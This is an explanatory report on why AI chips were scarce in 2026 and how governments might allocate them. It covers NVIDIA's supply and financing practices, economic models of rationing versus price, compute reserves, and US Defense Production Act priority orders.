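# How governments allocate scarce AI chips and pool computing power with allies

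## Why AI chips are scarce and who decides where they go today

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games, and the largest seller of them is the American company NVIDIA. For several years buyers have wanted more accelerators than the industry can make, and at present companies mostly decide who gets them. Chipmakers choose which cloud companies to supply first, and cloud companies choose who gets time on the machines. Price, contracts and the seller's own judgement all affect these choices.

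That arrangement is firm-level allocation. Under national allocation, a government decides who gets chips or time on them, or sets rules that bind the companies. Governments already do some of this. They license exports, buy machines and share out time on them, and several have begun to pool machines with allies or to match one country's chips with another's land and electricity. They all want compute, the capacity to run AI calculations, which people measure in chips, hours of chip time or electrical power. How far governments should go depends a good deal on what exactly is in short supply and how companies handle the shortage now.

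### From a design to a running machine

NVIDIA designs its chips and pays other firms to make them, and it named the main ones in a November 2026 press release. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) forms the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS, and two specialists, Amkor and SPIL, do some as well. Packaging sets the processor beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory and joins them with very dense wiring. The speed of that connection matters as much as the processor, because the processor sits idle until the model's numbers arrive from memory. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics supply the substrate, a small layered board that carries power and signals in and out of the package. Foxconn and other manufacturers assemble the result into servers and racks. NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts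 72 GPUs in one rack, and volume shipments began between August and October 2026.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. They cut it from the same wafers as phone memory, so every stack for an accelerator leaves less memory for everything else.

A rack can't run without a building and a great deal of electricity. SB Energy is developing a campus in Ohio where 4.25 gigawatts of capacity will power NVIDIA hardware for OpenAI. According to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, each generation of equipment there could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is roughly 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and everything else, or about as much as an electric kettle running continuously.

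### What was short in late 2026

On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, roughly calendar 2027. Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent. Kress attributed the difference to limited supply, which she expected to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of that year.

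If this year's sales are 100, customers want 200 next year and NVIDIA can deliver 170, so about 15 percent of demand will go unmet. This estimate is rough because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, and some of the 70 percent growth will come from higher prices, which NVIDIA had scheduled for the start of the fiscal year. In November, the company raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). But on 1 December, Kress told a conference that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*).

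It is harder to say which step in the supply chain causes the shortage. During the August call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to rank the constraints, suggesting power and buildings, memory, and wafers. Huang would not rank them and said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity.

NVIDIA's accounts are more informative, and they point to memory. The company's disclosed supply commitments, which are contracts to buy future parts and factory capacity, rose from $50.3 billion in autumn 2025 to $95.2 billion a quarter later (Fortune, 2026). They reached $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, a jump NVIDIA attributed primarily to memory. By 25 October they were $390 billion, more than three times the company's revenue for the quarter. *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis Through 2027* (Scott, 2026)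 puts the part that falls in fiscal 2028 at roughly $203 billion. The July figure for that year was $87 billion.

Memory prices have also been rising. Kress said in August that they had gone up more than NVIDIA expected and would rise further, and warned that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, would fall from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by the last quarter of the fiscal year. In October NVIDIA reported a margin of 74.8 percent, so little of that decline had happened yet. Buyers with less bargaining power were affected sooner. Apple's gross margin fell from 50.1 percent to 47.9 percent in one quarter, and its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that memory accounted for more than the whole decline, excluding one-off tariff refunds. Apple also raised the price of its newest high-end phones by $100, which Scott treats as a way to recover part of that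 cost.

Substrates and chipmaking capacity are in short supply as well as memory, and nothing in NVIDIA's figures shows that more memory alone would close the gap. Kinsus has agreed to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to NVIDIA to more than 3.5 times the current level, but the expansion is not due to be complete until the third quarter of 2028. TSMC has kept its investment near the top of its $52 billion to $56 billion range and still warns of tight capacity, Elly Rostoum noted in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

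Power is another constraint. Huang said that customers now have to secure land, electricity and buildings two or three years ahead. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), used a financial model of data centres in ten countries. It concluded that time to power, the wait from approval to the first running chips, affects returns more than any other outside factor it tested. A Wall Street analyst told the researchers that anyone with power for a GPU would find demand, "whatever the power costs".

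These accounts of whether chips or electricity are the bottleneck mostly describe different parties, so they conflict less than they seem to. NVIDIA runs out of parts, while a developer without a grid connection has nowhere to install the chips that are available. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, so a developer whose site is late tends to postpone its order, and the chips go to someone whose site is ready. Access to electricity therefore helps determine who gets chips in a shortage.

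### How companies divide the supply

Allocation begins before any accelerator is made. Memory makers, packagers and substrate makers sell their future output to buyers who commit early and for large sums. A chipmaker without such contracts will have fewer chips to sell, however good its design. Kerravala reports that NVIDIA's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Customers then reserve the chips years ahead. The largest are the hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centres worldwide. The neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs, are the next largest. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed in August 2026 to install another 2 million NVIDIA GPUs by the middle of 2028, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts, with deployments through 2030. New customers compete for the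 chips that these contracts leave over.

In many shortages, buyers secure supply by paying in advance, which gives the seller cash and proves that the order is real. NVIDIA has recently done the reverse, giving certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders spanning several quarters. Buyers with weak credit ratings can't expect such terms. These longer terms raised NVIDIA's average wait for payment from 45 days to 60 in a single quarter.

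Many of the keenest buyers have weak credit. Kress said the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. NVIDIA has responded by investing nearly $50 billion in such labs and guaranteeing up to $105 billion of obligations connected with the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will be the tenant and the hardware, with limited exceptions, will be exclusively NVIDIA's. It also promised another, unnamed lab credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts more. For neoclouds, it offers a take-or-pay commitment, which is a promise to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Banks will lend against that commitment, and NVIDIA takes a share of the rental income in return. Kress expected labs that rely on NVIDIA's balance sheet to make up about a quarter of its business in the following year.

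Critics call this circular financing because the seller is funding its own sales. Kress raised the charge unprompted and answered that the chips could go to other customers if a lab failed. That may well be right about the financial risk, but NVIDIA's choice of whose leases to guarantee also gives it a large say in who will have compute in 2029.

NVIDIA's discretion in choosing customers is clearest when a product is new. Early shipments of its Vera processor went to "lead partners", including Oracle's cloud and SpaceX's AI business, and shipments to AWS were to follow within the quarter. Nebius was to be the first to get the Groq 3 LPX, a new chip for fast responses. NVIDIA calls itself a neutral partner to every neocloud and government buyer because it owns no cloud and so does not compete with them, but its executives gave investors no rule for ranking customers. In the quarter to July,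 its data-centre sales were $48.7 billion to hyperscalers and $40.3 billion to everyone else. Some of what the other customers bought also ended up serving hyperscalers, which rent from neoclouds when their own data centres are full.

The last division of chips happens inside the cloud companies, where outsiders can see the least. Most hyperscalers also develop AI models and products, so outside customers compete with their own supplier for chips. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new GPUs went first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to research and development. The remainder went to Azure, the cloud that outside customers rent. Other companies may allocate chips differently, but outside customers face a long queue. By NVIDIA's count, the cloud industry's backlog of services that customers had signed for but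 not yet received had passed $2 trillion by August 2026, including ordinary cloud services as well as AI. The five largest hyperscalers expected to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, partly to reduce that backlog.

### Chips, time on chips, and access to models

Arguments about sharing compute often confuse three goods: chips, computing time on them, and the answers that AI models produce. NVIDIA sells the chips for the Ohio campus, and OpenAI, which has a twenty-year lease, controls the computing time. A hospital or ministry that subscribes to an OpenAI model gets only the model's answers.

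Whoever holds chips can train models on them, rent them out, or keep them for an emergency, but the state where they are located can inspect them or, in the extreme case, seize them. Chips are also slow to move and lose value quickly. Time on chips is far more flexible. An operator can give a thousand GPUs to a university one day and to a weather service the next, and users can train models without owning any chips, but their right to use them ends with the contract. Access to a model is the cheapest to grant and the easiest to withdraw. It requires almost no technical staff, and the provider controls which model is offered, what it will do and where the data go. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that most countries must choose between depending on a provider in this way and running limited models on conventional servers, because their data centres have no suitable GPUs.

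The value of a promise of "access to compute" may vary widely, depending on the kind of access and what the country wants to do with it. A country that wants translation or medical advice in its own language may need only access to a model, but one that wants to train a system on secret data will need time on machines it trusts, and probably machines of its own.

### Measuring a chip

Rules about chips need a unit, because one new accelerator can do the work of many old ones. American export controls use total processing performance (TPP):

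TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula includes a factor of two to count both operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number multiplied. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the published peak, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

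NVIDIA's H200, a chip of the older Hopper generation, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same 15,800. The multiplication by bit length exists for this purpose: a maker cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. (Some data sheets print figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip zeros. The rule ignores that.)

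Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory instead of 80, which makes it clearly better for running large models. A limit on TPP therefore does not restrict memory, the scarcest part in 2026.

### Where the compute is

About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, by the usual estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give that share for 2025 and put the European Union below 5 percent. Gomes cites a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI that also found about three quarters in the United States, with China second at about 15 percent. Epoch AI added up the peak speeds of known GPU clusters in 16-bit operations per second. For an H200, that speed is TPP divided by 16.

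The agreement between the two figures is weak confirmation, because both may well rest on the same count. *The Compute Coalition* dates its American share to May 2025, about when Epoch AI published. Epoch AI compiled its count from public reports about individual clusters and estimated that it had captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Such a count understates the share of any country whose operators publish little, which is a serious problem for the Chinese figure. The American lead is too large for such errors to reverse, but the count is too imprecise to show whether Europe has 3 percent or 7.

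Another method counts the places where customers can rent GPUs. In a 2024 count, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions in 39 countries and GPUs in 30 of them. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Compute looks much more evenly spread by this measure because a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand.

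Both methods record where machines are, but whoever controls them may be in another country. A GPU in Frankfurt owned by an American cloud company adds to Germany's total, but the company decides who can use it. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Evidence from 2026 is too patchy to produce a new set of shares. In June *The Compute Coalition* reported that all the major publicly known AI data centres in Europe together appeared to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It also reported that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large known concentration of working AI chips. Some of those gaps may be closing, because NVIDIA's sales to national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. China is the exception,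 because government decisions have already replaced the companies' own choices there. In the quarter to July, H200 chips that NVIDIA shipped to Chinese customers under American licences brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, and the company assumes no such sales in its forecasts.

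## The case for and against letting governments decide

The companies that now allocate chips answer to their shareholders. Supporters of letting governments decide point first to benefits that no buyer pays for. They also object to how large firms use their place in the queue.

### What prices leave out

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) argue in *Photons = Tokens* that if computing time goes to the highest bidder, the world will do too little work in basic science and public health. Finding out how bacteria resist antibiotics may benefit the public greatly but earn the researcher nothing, while finding out how to get more clicks on an advertisement pays at once. Buyers can also judge the value of routine commercial work in advance, but nobody knows what an exploratory project is worth until it is finished. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) makes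 the same case for American federal spending, arguing that someone should fund ideas that promise no direct profit because nobody can predict where the next advance will come from.

Safety research is a current example. Six AI and chip companies have committed in an accord with the White House to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. The accord reserves no compute for safety research, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes, and leaves open whether that compute should come from paying customers or other research.

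Buyers also ignore effects on national security. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington estimates that making 100,000 H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which use the same memory. On that estimate, the United States loses about 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. IFP assumes that the supply of this memory cannot grow, so its estimate is an upper limit. Sanders, Egan and Madigan conclude in *American AI companies can't get enough chips* that the shortage gives Washington more reason to ensure that each chip goes to its "highest-value use". The CEPA article compares the power to allocate hundreds of thousands of such chips to the power to grant basing rights or nuclear cooperation. None of this helps an official decide whether a bank, a laboratory or an air force should get chips first, and many economists would reply that prices are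 the way to find the highest-value use.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) makes a similar proposal on environmental grounds. It argues that where electricity or water is limited, data centres should stop treating all computing work as equally necessary.

The complaint about hoarding comes mainly from smaller customers. Digital Today reported that large cloud companies were meeting their own needs first and then those of their biggest clients, and that even startups backed by leading venture capital firms felt the shortage. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, warns that cloud companies in such a concentrated market could unfairly favor their own products. But a company that runs its chips day and night for its own products is not hoarding in the ordinary sense. Better evidence of idle chips comes from inside Google. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes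 Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's teams used to keep large, underused reserves of chips so they could respond quickly to a surge in demand. The capacity Google could reclaim was sometimes about as large as the capacity it had formally committed.

Another worry is that a dominant seller can decide which customers to serve first. NVIDIA had 92 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to the World Bank, so a customer it puts last has few alternatives. Litowitz and colleagues propose regulating the chip business like a utility. Electricity and telephone companies had to serve all customers at regulated rates and without discrimination. A similar rule would limit NVIDIA's discretion without requiring officials to choose its customers.

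In an emergency, offering more money is a slow way to get chips, because other customers have already signed contracts for the output. In June 2026 an industry coalition urged the Trump administration to act quickly on memory chips, because AI data centres were buying so many that other industries were at risk. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reported that prices could rise in the car, medical and telecommunications sectors. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing* gives the free-market answer, arguing that American states spent so long debating how to distribute Covid vaccines fairly that doses were delayed and people died as a result. That is a serious warning about allocation by committee, but it applies less to a single order for a known user.

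### Allocation as a form of AI governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats allocation as one of three ways policymakers can use compute, along with seeing who is building what and enforcing rules. Chips are better suited to allocation than data or algorithms because they are physical and countable, and a chip that one user is running is not available to anyone else.

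The paper describes four ways a government could allocate compute. A government could favour beneficial work, such as medicine or defences against cyberattacks, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. It could spread compute more evenly, between countries or between large companies and universities. It could speed up or slow down overall AI progress, and it could join other states in a large scientific project. The co-authors disagree about which of these would be wise. They also warn that extra compute is of little use to an organisation without the staff to run it.

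The most sweeping proposal from Sastry and colleagues is a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips and then resell them or rent out time on them. The reserve might review the state of AI safety every six months and, if it judged progress too fast, fill only half of each order. They expect it to pay fair market value so that chipmakers still have a reason to build factories, and it might use the American defence law that lets officials put an order first in line. They acknowledge that the reserve would push up prices, that its stock would lose value as newer chips appeared, and that it would give officials power over a whole technical field, which societies rarely grant.

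A simple annual limit on chip production looks worse in their account. It would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to pay, and discourage investment, without letting the government choose who gets the chips. The reserve allows that choice only because the government has bought the chips.

### When rationing beats price

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, asked whether prices or rationing better gets a scarce good to those who need it most. He thought the familiar arguments for each contained some truth. Prices favor people who want the good more, while equal rations ignore those differences. But prices also favor people with more money.

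His model gives each buyer a demand of

x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, and A and B are the same for everyone. Need is ε, which averages zero. The other personal quantity, λ, is the value of an extra dollar to that buyer. It averages one, and is low for the rich and high for the poor. If x̄ is the supply per buyer, the ideal share is x̄ + ε, which is what each person would buy if all had the same income. Weitzman measured each method by its average squared distance from that ideal. An equal ration misses by V[ε], the variance of need. The market misses by B²p²V[λ], where V[λ] is the variance in the value of a dollar and p is the price at which demand equals supply. The advantage of price over rationing is therefore

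δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]

Allocating by price works better than rationing when needs differ widely but incomes do not, while rationing works better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

Suppose four buyers share 400 chips. A is 150, need is 30 above or below average, and λ is 0.5 for a rich buyer and 1.5 for a poor one. At the market price, Bp is 50.

| Buyer | Ideal | Market price | Equal ration |
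|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 130 | 155 | 100 |
| Poor, high need | 130 | 105 | 100 |
| Rich, low need | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Poor, low need | 70 | 45 | 100 |

Each buyer's share differs from the ideal by 25 chips under the market and by 30 under rationing, so the market does better. If the supply falls to 280, the price rises until Bp is 80. The market's error then grows to 40 chips while the ration's stays at 30, so rationing does better, even though nobody's needs or income have changed. Weitzman notes that, other things equal, a higher price strengthens the case for rationing because differences in income then matter more.

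The model holds supply fixed and leaves out who receives the money buyers pay, which Weitzman admits may be the most important consideration of all. He also considers letting people sell their rations. Resale leaves buyer and seller better off by their own judgement, but the chips may not end up with those who need them most.

For AI chips, Weitzman's formula gives reasons to use both prices and rationing, because needs and budgets both vary enormously. An equal ration would make no sense, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once and many organisations need none. Governments instead propose to give more to the users they consider most deserving. In Weitzman's model, a government that could identify those users would do better than either prices or equal rationing. National allocation depends on officials being able to do this, a possibility Weitzman sets aside because governments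 usually lack the information, authority or inclination.

Later theorists have kept his main point. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), economists have shown since 2021 that the best scheme may include rationing if money is worth different amounts to different people. *Market Equilibria With Buying Rights* (2025) also reports that markets work best when willingness to pay matches the priorities of whoever designs the system. A public laboratory on a small budget may be a high priority but unable to pay much.

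### One hundred chips, a firm and a laboratory

Suppose a seller has 100 chips to allocate for a year. A firm can use all of them and would earn $50,000 from each. Its customers would gain another $10,000 per chip, so the social value is $60,000 per chip. A public laboratory can use up to 40 chips and can afford only $30,000 for each, but its research is worth $90,000 per chip to the public.

| | Firm | Laboratory | Social value | Extra public money |
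|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 100 chips | 0 | $6.0 million | none |
| Order at the market price | 60 | 40 | $7.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Subsidy to the laboratory | 60 | 40 | $7.2 million | $0.8 million |

In the market, the firm outbids the laboratory for every chip. An order that puts the laboratory first adds $1.2 million of social value, but the 40 chips cost $2 million at $50,000 each, and the laboratory has only $1.2 million. A subsidy of just over $20,000 per chip would cover the $800,000 shortfall and get the laboratory the same chips without an order. The government could make its order appear to cost nothing by fixing the price at $30,000 per chip, but the seller would then lose the $800,000.

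A tight budget is a poor reason for a government to command chips it could buy, because doing so only moves the cost to someone who did not vote for it. Most of the arguments about research and security are arguments for spending money, and several people who make them say so. The World Bank recommends targeted subsidies for researchers and small firms, and Litowitz and colleagues want public investment modeled on science funding.

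Giving money also protects better against mistakes. If the laboratory's research is really worth only $45,000 per chip, moving the 40 chips there loses $600,000 of value, and neither an order nor a chips-only subsidy would reveal the error. With an unrestricted grant, the director could hire two more scientists instead. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer cash to gifts in kind, though the question is disputed.

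Subsidies also have a limit. If three such laboratories each want 40 chips and all receive generous subsidies, they will bid against one another for 100 chips. The price will rise, and much of the public money will go to the seller.

The better reason for ordering a firm to give up its chips is that bargaining takes time. Suppose the firm already holds all 100 chips and the laboratory needs 40 next month for an emergency. The government offers to buy them back, and the firm asks $85,000 each because stopping now would ruin a half-finished training run. If that is true, taking a chip costs society $95,000, including the losses to the firm's customers, and the government should leave the chips where they are. An order would have taken them without anyone learning this. But the firm may be bluffing because it knows the government is desperate, or the government may not have time to bargain with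 a dozen holders. An order with compensation afterwards avoids both problems. This is a good argument for orders, but it is much narrower than the general argument for supporting research.

### Objections and replies

Officials may not know enough to allocate chips well. Google's planners had this problem within one company. Sivan and colleagues report that they understood the broad goals but often did not know how urgent a job was, how many chips it needed or where it could run. Engineers knew those things but could not judge their work against everyone else's. A ministry weighing the needs of hospitals, banks and armies would know even less than Google's planners did. Google set up an internal market for training chips. Managers give each business unit a share of purchasing power, its teams receive credits, and software resets the price of each type of chip about once a minute so that demand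 matches supply. Chips in the market pool were busy 93 percent of the time, against 75 percent in a pool of similar size with fixed quotas. Jobs that ran only because chips happened to be free filled a third of the quota pool and under 6 percent of the market pool. However, these figures compare two working systems and do not come from a controlled experiment, and a busy chip may be doing unimportant work.

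The reply is that, in the same system, Google's managers still decide which units matter most, but they allocate purchasing power instead of chips. A government can do the same by funding laboratories. Google's experience also shows the limit on subsidies. If a unit issues more credits without getting a larger share of purchasing power, each credit is worth less.

An official who hands out chips directly has to rank applicants by some score. In a simple model by Litowitz and colleagues, where a score is true value plus unrelated noise, the real share of the apparent gain from picking high scorers equals the square of the correlation between score and value. At a correlation of 0.7, about half of the gain is real, and a larger pool of applicants does not improve that share. They were writing about AI benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to grant applications. Price is also an imperfect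 measure of value, and it may be a worse one for basic research.

Another objection is that government allocation invites lobbying. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how an American law for wartime mobilisation became a general tool with which presidents of both parties subsidise favoured industries. Sastry and colleagues also expect companies to try to use such powers for their own ends, and warn that central control can entrench inequality and suppress dissent. Once officials can move a customer up the queue, every industry has a reason to argue that it is essential. The coalition that asked for help with memory chips may well have had a good case, but later applicants will have good cases too.

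Defenders of a public role answer that a few companies already decide, by what Litowitz and colleagues call "platform fiat", and owe the public no explanation. A government can publish its criteria and let courts review its decisions. This argument depends on the rules, because a secret government order would be no improvement on a company's secret customer list. Grabow's complaint is about subsidies, so it still applies if governments pay companies instead of ordering them, although a subsidy appears in a budget, where opponents can find it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a third option, in which the people who depend on a shared resource write its rules and monitor one another. This may work better for sharing a university cluster than for allocating NVIDIA's chips.

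Free-market writers focus mainly on supply. The Future of Freedom Foundation objects that schemes for sharing goods without prices treat those goods "like manna from heaven", even though the way goods are divided affects how much people produce. High prices encourage chipmakers to produce more, and a government weakens that incentive when it takes chips for less than the market price.

Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) offers a partial reply, arguing that rising demand brings more goods in a competitive industry but mostly higher prices in a concentrated one. The chip market in 2026 looks like the concentrated case. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, reprinted in April, reported that the rental price of NVIDIA's H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen about 30 percent since November, and the three big memory makers had already sold most of their output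 for the year. New factories for advanced chips take two to four years or longer, according to Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), and past losses have made manufacturers cautious about expanding.

A high price this year therefore adds few chips this year, but it does affect what companies will build for 2029, so the objection still holds over the longer term. Its strength depends on what the government pays. A government order at the market price leaves the chipmaker's revenue intact, while a price cap reduces it. Even an order at the market price weakens investment somewhat, because customers will commit less money in advance if the state can take their place in the queue, and those commitments help pay for new capacity.

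The last objection is that governments would be rationing the wrong thing. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power the "significant binding constraint" on AI progress, and the Carnegie study's model of data-centre returns also gives great weight to delays in getting power. On this view, governments should approve power lines and issue building permits, which only they can do, and leave chips to the companies that know how to sell them.

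CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, agrees that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but finds that the tightest limit was shifting to chip production in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* likewise describes cloud companies that would spend more if factories could make enough processors and memory. The evidence currently suggests that chips are the main limit, but this has changed once in two years and could change again before a new allocation law takes effect. Faster permits would help a laboratory that has no site for its chips, but while chips remain the limit, faster permits for everyone would mostly lengthen the queue for NVIDIA's chips.

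## Priority orders: how a government can move itself to the front of the queue

A government that needs chips next month and cannot bargain with a dozen holders needs a legal way to go first. In the United States, Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept certain orders, called rated orders, and fill them before ordinary orders, including those that came in earlier. The government still pays for the goods like any other customer.

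The Pentagon uses this power to put priority ratings on about 400,000 contracts a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course from the Commerce Department agency that runs the system for industrial goods. Contractors then place roughly 400,000 more rated orders with their own suppliers. For AI chips, the power's effectiveness would depend mostly on how far it reaches into a supply chain that runs through Taiwan and South Korea.

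### Who may rate an order

A 2012 executive order divides the president's authority among six departments. Agriculture covers food, for example, and Energy covers all forms of energy. Commerce covers everything not assigned to the others, including chips, servers and computing services.

Before anyone can rate an order, one of three departments must determine in writing that the programme behind it is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Defense Department does this for military programmes, the Energy Department for energy programmes, and Homeland Security for all others. Commerce has authorised these three departments, as well as the health department and the government's general purchasing agency, to rate orders for approved programmes. Companies, other agencies and foreign governments can also ask for permission, which is decided case by case, according to the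 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*.

The law defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and military or infrastructure help to foreign countries. An electricity company defending its network against cyberattack could plausibly qualify for priority on GPUs, but a university studying bacteria probably could not, unless one of the three departments made the work part of an approved programme. The Act therefore fits the case for national allocation on security and emergency grounds much better than the case based on neglected research.

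Electricity for the same machines comes under different rules. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counts six separate priority systems in its report *Defense Production Act*, and the Energy Department runs the one for power. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump let the two departments each use certain energy powers under the Act independently. An agency that wants to open a data centre quickly might need help under two systems, one for the machines and one for their power.

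### What a supplier must do

A valid rated order has four parts: a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is for national defence and that the supplier must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The rating combines a priority level, either DO or DX, with a code for the programme. DO-A7, for instance, covers military electronics and communications equipment. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over unrated ones. At present, only the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary approves DX ratings.

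Any company located in the United States must accept a rated order for something it normally supplies, even at the expense of earlier unrated orders. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) directive states the same rule for the department's own staff. The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though in an emergency the government can demand an answer within six hours. If the company still can't meet the requested delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

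The company cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it doesn't have to charge less. It may also turn away a customer who won't meet its usual payment terms. A rating therefore does not help a buyer who is short of money, such as the public laboratory in the earlier example.

The maximum penalty for wilfully breaking the rules is a year in prison and a fine of $10,000, less than the price of one high-end accelerator. Companies have another reason to comply, since the regulation protects them from damages claims over delays caused by a rated order. But an AI company whose chips arrive two months late because of such an order cannot recover its losses from the seller. This makes the American system harsher than a priority order with compensation, the approach that makes the most sense in an emergency.

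### A chipmaker's queue, before and after

Suppose a seller in California ships 10,000 GPUs a month. It has sold everything through March and has 3,000 GPUs still unsold for April. In early January, a government agency places a DO order for 3,000 GPUs, for delivery by the end of February.

| Month | Before the order | If two customers wait | If one customer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Cloud company 10,000 | Cloud company 10,000 | Cloud company 10,000 |
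| February | Cloud company 4,000, neocloud 6,000 | Cloud company 4,000, government 3,000, neocloud 3,000 | Cloud company 4,000, government 3,000, neocloud 3,000 |
| March | Neocloud 4,000, start-up 3,000, university 3,000 | Neocloud 7,000, university 3,000 | Neocloud 4,000, start-up 3,000, university 3,000 |
| April | Bank 7,000, unsold 3,000 | Bank 7,000, start-up 3,000 | Bank 7,000, neocloud 3,000 |

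Without a rating, the agency would have waited for the unsold chips in April. With one, it gets 3,000 GPUs two months sooner, a gain of 6,000 GPU-months, and the other customers together lose the same amount. In the third column, the neocloud and the start-up each wait a month for 3,000 chips. In the last column, the neocloud waits two months for 3,000 chips and no other customer is delayed.

The seller chooses between these outcomes. It must reschedule unrated orders that conflict with the rated one, but the regulation does not specify which customer has to wait. A seller that wants to keep its largest buyers happy can protect the cloud company's order and delay a start-up's instead.

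A DX rating matters only when the seller cannot fill both DX and DO orders on time. If a DX order for 5,000 GPUs arrived at the start of February for delivery that month, the seller could fill it alongside the DO order and make unrated customers wait. If the DX order were for 9,000, the two orders would exceed the month's production. The DX customer would get all 9,000 GPUs, and the DO customer would get 1,000 in February and the remaining 2,000 in March.

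Ratings lose their value when agencies issue too many of them. If agencies rated orders for 15,000 GPUs a month when only 10,000 were available, the rating alone could not settle who got them. The United States had this problem in the Second World War, when military buyers issued far more high-priority orders than factories could fill. The government responded with allocation, dividing up the steel, copper and aluminium itself.

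### How far a rating travels

A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on when it orders the parts it needs to fill that order. For example, a company with a rated order for a navigation system must order the semiconductors for it under the same rating, and the chipmaker must then do the same with its own suppliers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Companies can leave the rating off orders below $125,000 if the parts will arrive on time without it.

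A priority rating has no legal force over a factory abroad, no matter who owns it. The rules bind TSMC's plant in Arizona because it is in the United States, but not an American company's factory in Taiwan. The Arizona plant began producing wafers for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. Samsung and SK Hynix make their high-bandwidth memory mainly in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes much of its own in Taiwan.

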